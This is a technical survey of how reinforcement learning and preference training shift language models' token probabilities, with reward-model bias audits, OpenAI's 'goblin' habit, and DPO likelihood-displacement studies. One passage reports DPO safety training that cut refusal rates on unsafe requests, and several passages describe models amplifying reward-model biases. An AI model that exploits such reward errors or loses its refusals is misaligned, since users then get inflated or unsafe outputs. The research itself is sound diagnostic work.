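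Researchers often count a position as changed when its JS divergence exceeds a threshold of 0.1, which would miss the probability of "Canberra" going from 60% to 80%. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which compares a base model with a teacher, uses 0.06 and selects 9.74% of tokens. There is no natural threshold, so it is better to report several, as *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) does, or to use a high percentile of the divergences in the control run.

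Besides the shuffled-score runs, another useful control is to run the same model twice over the same text, which shows how much numerical error the software adds. *Sparse but Critical* has no random-reward control, so its figures include any effects of noise and optimizer asymmetries. Wei and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they cannot tell how much their results would vary between runs.

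A fair comparison also has to account for how predictable the text is. Judged spans tend to contain names and numbers, where several tokens are plausible, while much of the rest is grammar that can hardly change. The Qwen team found that the models were already confident at most of the positions that didn't change. Judged spans should therefore be compared with untargeted tokens at which the reference model was about equally uncertain. Otherwise, judged spans may look like the target of the training only because their tokens were easier to change.

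### How much of a response changes

The main experiment in *Sparse but Critical* (ICLR 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter constraints. The team sampled 32 responses to each problem in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They also examined three smaller base models, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the models' own training data.

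On AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. A 1,000-token response would therefore have up to 170 changed positions under DAPO and up to 20 under SimpleRL. DAPO also raised the model's accuracy more, from 8% to 45%, compared with 26% for SimpleRL.

The two recipes differ in several respects, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. For a closer comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO and varied only the upper clipping limit. The run with the limit at 0.2 left more positions unchanged than the run at 0.28, but its largest changes were larger.

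Whether reinforcement learning produces sparse change depends on the training method. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on 30 hard mathematics prompts in *Rebellious Student*. GRPO again stayed close to the base model at most positions, while their own method, RLRT, changed far more positions. When a response is correct, RLRT gives extra credit to the tokens that the same model would have assigned a lower probability if it had seen a correct solution.

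At the positions where the Qwen team found large changes, training had mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, about 5% of the new top tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

The word alone does not show whether a position has changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, yet the great majority of its occurrences hardly changed. Counting which words became more common would miss this because it ignores context.

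The team also followed one training run through its checkpoints, using the final model's responses as the fixed text. The largest divergences grew fastest, and the set of changed positions resembled the final set only near the end of training. An early checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to where the finished model will have drifted.

### The start of a response

Average divergence in *Sparse but Critical* is highest at the start of a response and falls through the middle. It rises modestly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses vary widely, with large changes scattered throughout.

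Preference training also concentrates drift at the start of responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its SFT starting point on 1,000 general instructions. The KL divergence was high in the first tokens and then fell sharply. They attribute this to preference data in which the early parts of two responses already show which response is better. Reward models trained on only the first half of each response did about as well as those trained on complete responses, so in this case part of the early change may be intended.

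Wei and colleagues found an early change that is harder to justify. They trained two base models either on mathematics or on following explicit instructions, such as length limits and required keywords, and measured the effects of each kind of training on both kinds of prompt. The first token changed most in every combination. On AIME problems, its average JS divergence was 9.8 to 106.7 times that of tokens in the interior of the response.

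After instruction training, the most likely first token on these problems was "Answer", and the models tended to give a result straight away instead of working step by step. Before training, "Answer" had an average first-token probability of only 1.9% in one base model and 0.4% in the other. The instruction checker had rewarded compliance with the stated constraints, but training also changed how the models answered mathematics problems.

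### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The Qwen team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Far more positions changed strongly in this model than in the DAPO model, and its divergence was higher throughout the response. It also more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions with both methods. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

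| Measure | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| KL on mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL on instruction following (IFEval) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average shift in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The second row is the most relevant to collateral drift, because neither model had trained on such prompts. Divergence on these prompts was less than a quarter of its level on mathematics after reinforcement learning, and about three quarters after SFT. One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. Token ranks had shifted at 14 positions for the reinforcement learning model and at 158 for an SFT model, including at words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". These counts are not adjusted for length, so a longer response will raise them.

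SFT trains the model to imitate every token, so some of the dense change on mathematics is intended. But the training was not meant to put reasoning words in a resignation email. Such drift may or may not also predict forgetting.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Even a large divergence may not matter for the task, so the Qwen team tested its effect with cross-sampling, in which two models write one response together. In the forward version, the base model writes until the JS divergence at the next position exceeds a threshold. The trained model then chooses that one token, and the base model continues from there. In the reverse version, the trained model writes and the base model chooses the tokens at positions above the threshold.

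The table gives the number of swaps after which accuracy had roughly reached the other model's level. The count excludes swaps in which both models chose the same token.

| Problems and training | Main writer | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
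| AIME 2024, DAPO | base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

A small share of tokens therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When the team swapped tokens at random positions instead, accuracy rose only slowly. Accuracy also changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain does not come from a single token. Because many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, a developer cannot identify harmless drift just by reading the words.

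The experiment tests the changed positions as a group, so the result could look the same even if 100 of the 280 swaps had no effect on accuracy. The thresholds also varied between set-ups, from 0.03 to 0.1 in this table, so the shares are not strictly comparable.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on the opening alone. When they forced their instruction-trained models to begin mathematics answers in the old way, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose for both models. The models still had some of the ability, but the new opening had made it harder to use. Forcing the new opening on the original models lowered this chance for one and had a neutral or positive effect on the other.

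### Changed tokens and intended changes

*Sparse but Critical* uses mostly mathematical texts and does not mark the judged spans, which limits the reassurance it often gives people worried about drift. A checker of mathematical answers reads only the final result, so nearly all the changed positions lie outside the judged span. Cross-sampling shows that many of these changes are useful, but not how many of the others are collateral drift.

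Separating the two requires estimating each token's effect on the score. Kim and colleagues define a position's influence as the average distance between the chance of success after each possible token and the overall chance of success at that point. In the example where either opener leads to Canberra 60% of the time, the opener's influence is zero and the city's is 0.48. A developer can estimate influence by sampling several continuations after each likely token, which is practical for a selection of strongly changed positions. A large divergence at a position with almost no influence is good evidence of collateral drift.

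No published experiment appears to compare judged spans with untargeted tokens after training on whole-response rewards. The closest is in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. They then marked factual claims in long answers as supported or unsupported and measured the KL divergence on each group.

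| Author of the text | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The model changed about 31% more on unsupported claims in the original model's text, and 24% more in its own. This is the desired direction, but the difference is modest and may arise because a model is less certain where it makes things up. The reward also went to corrections the model wrote in a separate context, and the comparison leaves out the words between the claims, where openers and stock phrases would be.

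## Checking what the reward pays for before training

The measurements described so far compare a trained model with its starting point. Developers can detect one cause of unwanted change before training begins, by testing whether the reward is higher for responses with some incidental feature. This test needs only a set of responses and the reward model or checking program, so it takes far less compute than a training run.

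### Pairs that differ in one feature

Changing only one feature of a response and scoring both versions with the same prompt shows how that feature affects the reward. This is better than comparing the average score of responses that have the feature with the average of those that lack it, which misleads when the feature tends to come with others. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity.

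A program can replace one word or phrase with another. Replacing "Certainly!" with "Sure!" in a thousand responses and averaging the score differences shows how much the opener affects the score. Changing tone or jargon takes a language model, which tends to alter other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with film reviews that began with a vowel and had typos added to them. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but only because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing only those two versions would have suggested a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel.

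Their remedy is to rewrite twice. Let $y'$ be the rewritten response without the feature, and $y''$ a rewrite of $y'$ that restores it. The estimated effect of the feature is the average of

$$r(x, y'') - r(x, y')$$

In the example, the second rewrite also scored −5.6, which gives the correct effect of zero. The method works on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions and these changes add to the score independently of the feature. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than simple averages suggested.

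Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests both, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations GPT-4o proposed for score differences passed both tests, depending on the reward model.

The harder problem is knowing which features to test. Length, flattery and overconfidence are the obvious candidates. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five strong reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found that these features still affect scores, so even a reward model with a high benchmark score needs an audit. But a fixed list misses unexpected biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine candidate biases, and found that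 one leading reward model often favoured redundant spacing. In a simpler search, the developer samples several responses to each prompt from the model about to be trained. For every word, the developer compares the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without it, then runs the swap test on the words with the largest differences.

Audit results also depend on the prompts. *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for editing reward models, notes that the superficial features that matter vary between datasets. An audit should therefore cover every dataset in the planned training mix.

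### How large a preference matters

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit, as the earlier example of a small bonus for an opener showed. The table repeats that calculation for a feature that appears in half of all responses before training, assuming that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly and that training runs to its end point.

| Raters choose the version with the feature | Score difference | Final share at $\beta = 0.1$ | Final share at $\beta = 0.05$ |
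|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 98% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Rare features grow in the same proportion but stay rare for longer. With a score difference of 0.20 and $\beta = 0.1$, a phrase that appears in 1 in 1,000 responses would end up in about 7 in 1,000. Most responses would still lack it, but regular users might notice it.

No single score difference is therefore safe for every run. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt helps, because GRPO does the same when it computes advantages. A difference of 0.1 is minor if those scores typically vary by 5 points, but substantial if they vary by 0.2. A small effect with the same sign in most datasets deserves more attention than a larger one that changes sign, because effects in the same direction add up during training.

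The reward model may already have exaggerated the raters' preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On new pairs built to differ mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, mostly because the models favoured jargon much more often.

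Tests with people need large samples to detect small preferences. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52.4% preference from an even split, a test needs roughly 3,400 independent choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people 100 pairs per feature, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Testing a reward model takes far fewer pairs, because its scores give an exact difference for each pair.

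### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the two words a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming. At $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of only 52.5% for responses with "goblin" could eventually produce the 175% rise, although OpenAI has not published its actual settings.

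The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could then select a "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

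OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference. An audit of one dataset picked at random would have had almost a one in four chance of missing the preference.

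This comparison keeps the task constant but not the rest of the response. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably also more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing "a little goblin" with "a little bug" in the same sentence would have shown whether the creature itself raised the score. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

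The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. During training, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training. The absolute rise was much smaller outside Nerdy because the words were far rarer there, but it affected the other 97.5% of responses.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of spread in a controlled setting. They used SFT to train two small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested the models under other prompts.

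| Model and training | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the models' default behaviour. After training under a playful-mentor prompt, which is more like Nerdy, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that habits spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. This fits with goblins being concentrated in Nerdy responses, although training a model to imitate examples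 that all contain goblins teaches the habit much more directly than rewarding playfulness does.

The reward made creature words more common in the model's samples, and reusing some of those samples as SFT training examples may have strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

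OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy responses. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned talk of such creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. Developers who reuse model outputs could catch such a habit earlier by comparing word frequencies in the new examples with those in an older model's outputs.

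### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Goblins came from a reward for one personality, but words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" are common in many chat models' writing, and human raters may be the source. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They then asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The result was inconclusive because the 607 relevant ratings left a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, too wide to detect a slight preference. Participants also tended to dislike abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

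Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a different method. They gave two versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also gone through post-training, including DPO.

| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
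|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is clear, but the exact percentage reported, 8,342%, means little because the base model's rate corresponds to a single use in 2.3 million words. "Radar" is probably on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and the instruct model stayed on topic. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written second halves.

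The comparison cannot show that preference training caused the change, because the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions, use tools and refuse unsafe requests. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but isolating its effect would require comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO.

They therefore tested whether people prefer text with these words. The instruct model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. After removing versions with notorious words such as "realm", the researchers scored each remaining version by how many suspect words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They selected 30 pairs with large differences in this score and nearly equal lengths. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa, from countries where many companies hire such raters. They excluded almost half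 of the recruits for failing attention checks, not finishing the survey or answering implausibly fast, which left 4,039 ratings.

Participants chose the version richer in suspect words 52.4% of the time. A simple test gives a probability below 1% of a deviation this large if the true split were even, but it treats all the ratings as independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance they report for it tests the rate against 0% rather than 50%. The model's figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%, so the experiment does not firmly exclude an even split.

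If the preference is real, it could raise a feature's share from 50% to 72% at $\beta = 0.1$, which is large enough to matter. But participants compared whole texts that were selected for their large differences and may also vary in sentence structure, so the result does not measure how much they value any single word. Participants chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have noticed the word and disliked it, although Juzek and Ward say this explanation needs more data.

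### Was the feature wanted?

Raters may like such words. The model would then have learned a preference they expressed, and its new vocabulary would not be an accident of credit assignment. An audit can test this explanation by giving the same matched pairs to the reward model and to people.

| Reward model favours the feature | People favour it in matched pairs | Likely explanation if training increases it |
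|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a rewarded preference |
| yes | no | an error in the reward model |
| no | yes or no | noise, optimizer asymmetry, shared parameters or a link with better answers |

Lists are an example of a rewarded preference. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly agreed. The preference for jargon looks more like an error in the reward model. This difference affects the remedy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs that labelled the version with the feature as worse, disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training had removed a preference that people shared.

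People's general priorities are a poor guide to what their ratings will reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety. Length was not on the list, but it had the strongest association with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, so length may have been a proxy for information. The study compared existing responses, so it does not show that padding would have raised ratings by the same amount. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

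A clear preference in matched pairs does not show that users will want the trained habit, because raters see one response at a time while users see hundreds. As OpenAI notes, a single "little goblin" can be charming. To test the habit, developers would have to show people a series of responses in which the feature appears as often as they expect it to after training.

The raters may also differ from the users. Juzek and Ward observe that preference data often comes from workers in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. They have not found that regional English explains why models overuse the word, and hurried raters anywhere might treat certain words as a sign of quality. An audit can reveal these disagreements, but developers must decide whose preferences the model should follow.

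An audit also examines only the reward, and Reber and colleagues caution that a reward model's sensitivity to a feature does not directly predict how a model trained with that reward will behave. If a word becomes more common during training even though swapping it doesn't change the score, the shuffled-score control described earlier can show whether noise or the optimizer is responsible.

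## What preference pairs do to the tokens they share

DPO has no separate reward model to audit, but its loss shows which tokens each preference pair makes more or less likely. Words that both responses share at the start cancel exactly, but words they share after they diverge don't, and these can make even the chosen response less likely.

### The loss, token by token

Let $a_t$ be the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model. For a chosen response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$, DPO computes a margin $m$ and minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

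$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t a_t^w - \sum_t a_t^l\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the size of the update but not its direction. The update follows

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid x, y_{<t}^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid x, y_{<t}^l)\right]$$

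The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training and falls below 0.01 once the margin reaches 5. It is the same for every token in the pair.

Suppose both responses open with "Certainly! The capital of Australia is". At each of these positions, the context and next token are identical, so both sums contain the same term and the subtraction removes it. The opening can still change, but only because the update from later tokens changes parameters that the opening also uses. After the responses first differ, a word that appears in both follows a different context in each, so its gradients differ and no longer cancel.

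In the example below, the model has two options at each position. It names Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney otherwise. It then writes a full stop or a comma, and the probability of a full stop is 90% after "Canberra" and 60% after "Sydney". The example assumes that any change to the full stop's logit after one city applies equally after the other. All values are first-order approximations, to be multiplied by the step size and by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

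| Logit | Push from chosen response | Push from rejected response | Net push | Log-probability change, chosen token | Log-probability change, rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Canberra" | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.80 | −1.20 |
| Full stop | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.06 | −0.24 |

The full stop becomes less likely in both responses, although the annotator had no objection to it. The model already gave it a high probability after "Canberra", so the upward push there is weak, while the downward push after "Sydney" is four times as strong. One full stop has little effect, but if 14 shared tokens like it followed the city, their combined loss of 0.84 would exceed the city's gain of 0.80, and the chosen response as a whole would become less likely.

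SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. A token in a shared opening has a weight of $1/|y^w| - 1/|y^l|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. This weight is zero only when the lengths match. If the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 20, "Certainly" gets a push of +0.025, about a third of the +0.07 for "Canberra". If the lengths are swapped, "Certainly" gets −0.025. In data with a verbosity bias, the chosen response is usually longer, so SimPO would push shared openings down in most pairs, and larger batches would not average this out.

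The two responses in a preference pair share much of their text. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that only 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in a well-known preference dataset, and 85.9% of the tokens that the two responses in a pair shared.

### Why both responses can fall together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, these log-probabilities change in proportion to

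$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

Their difference, $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$, is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so to first order the step never narrows the margin. However, if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely, and if it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, the rejected one becomes more likely. These cannot both happen in the same step. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient was often the larger one, so both responses become less likely more often than both become more likely. A rise in both would be worse in safety training, which aims to make the rejected response rarer.

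Researchers tested the role of shared words by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one gave the wrong label. When the response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely during training. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some shared words were almost identical in the two responses.

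The formula does not fully explain these results. In the formats with extra words, the chosen response's likelihood fell even though the measured gradients met the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for a single small step is too loose. Their results on summarization data fit the formula better. DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses there, while methods with an additional term for the chosen response's likelihood raised it. Yuan and colleagues also note that SimPO's averaging stops a much longer response from dominating the update.

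*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses also dropped sharply on held-out test data.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the chosen response loses must go to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this loss "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

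Displacement can happen even when responses are short. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time, each calling for a one-word answer. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
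| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

This differs from the example, where "Canberra" could only gain, because the example treats each logit as separately adjustable. A real network computes a token's logit as the dot product of a hidden state (its internal vector at that position) and the token's output vector. Training can widen the margin by moving the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose output vector points in that direction.

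Suppose output vectors had two components, one for negation and one for being a plain answer, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1.5, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference between them is (−0.5, 1). A step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.75 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.5. A model that started at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" would end at 84%, 3% and 13%. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves a direction that favours "Yes".

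The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written itself. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts. In most pairs the two responses differed only in how they refused, and the update weakened their shared tendency to refuse.

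Developers can look for risky pairs before training. Razin and colleagues score each pair by summing the hidden states over each response, taking the dot product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On subsets of 512 pairs, higher scores always went with a larger fall in the probability of the chosen responses, while the number of edits between the two responses predicted little. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

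Another part of the lost probability goes to the tokens the model already considered likeliest. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down a token raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the likeliest token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last with a step size of 1. The new probabilities are 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The likeliest token gains nine percentage points, mostly from the two tokens that the update did not target.

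Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response during DPO on small models, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. All of them eventually became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely token, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63. This could make a model repetitive, since it concentrates probability on continuations that were already likely.

Squeezing affects the text after the first word where the two responses differ. It does not occur at that word itself if only the logits matter, because the contexts are identical and the extra terms cancel. It is strongest when the rejected text was already unlikely, as with pairs written by people or other models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train on both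 chosen and rejected responses with SFT first, which makes the rejected ones more likely. After the model had four further passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the usual pipeline's 69% of the time, and Claude 60%. But sampling responses from the model being trained is not enough, since the refusal experiment did this and still went wrong.

It is more useful to distinguish squeezing from likelihood displacement, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one effect. Displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability, entanglement is a condition on the gradients that produces this fall, and squeezing is one account of where the lost probability goes. In the experiments with "No" and "Never", part of it went to "Yes", which has the opposite meaning and may not have been the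 model's most probable alternative.

### A shift shared by both responses

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme outcome, in which a model ranks responses almost perfectly but can no longer write coherently. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses about driving, ranked by the severity of their consequences. Their loss resembled SimPO's, using the average log-probability per token and no reference model. On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample.

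The cause lay in the final hidden states. Let $\Delta h_t$ be the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states at position $t$ of a fixed text. The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the average of $\Delta h_t$ over all positions in a set of rejected responses. The offsets of chosen and rejected responses pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.83 to 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction. If training had moved different positions in different directions, the offsets would have been close to zero.

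A loss that depends only on score differences does little to prevent a shift in the hidden state that both responses share. If an update lowers both responses' scores by 10 nats, the difference between them and the loss stay the same. A shared shift does not change both scores equally, because its effect depends on the words and their contexts, but the changes were nearly equal in four collapsing runs studied by Li and colleagues. Adding the trained offset to the original model lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token and changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

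The offset also adds a fixed amount to each token's logit at every position. If it favours one token by more than the original model preferred a sensible one, that token becomes the most likely choice almost everywhere. This differs from squeezing, because these tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats behind the model's first choice.

Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed within six times the standard training length. Twelve settled on a single token, and the other two mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B did not collapse, but Li and colleagues trained the last two for only three times the standard length. Training all parameters of Llama-2-7B gave the same result as training a small adapter.

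Li and colleagues then manipulated the offset directly, which gives stronger evidence about its role than the measurements alone:

- Adding it to the untrained Llama-2 model made the model produce the unwanted token on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not.
- Hiding it from the loss during training, by subtracting it from the hidden states used to score rejected responses, prevented the collapse in the main Llama-2 run.
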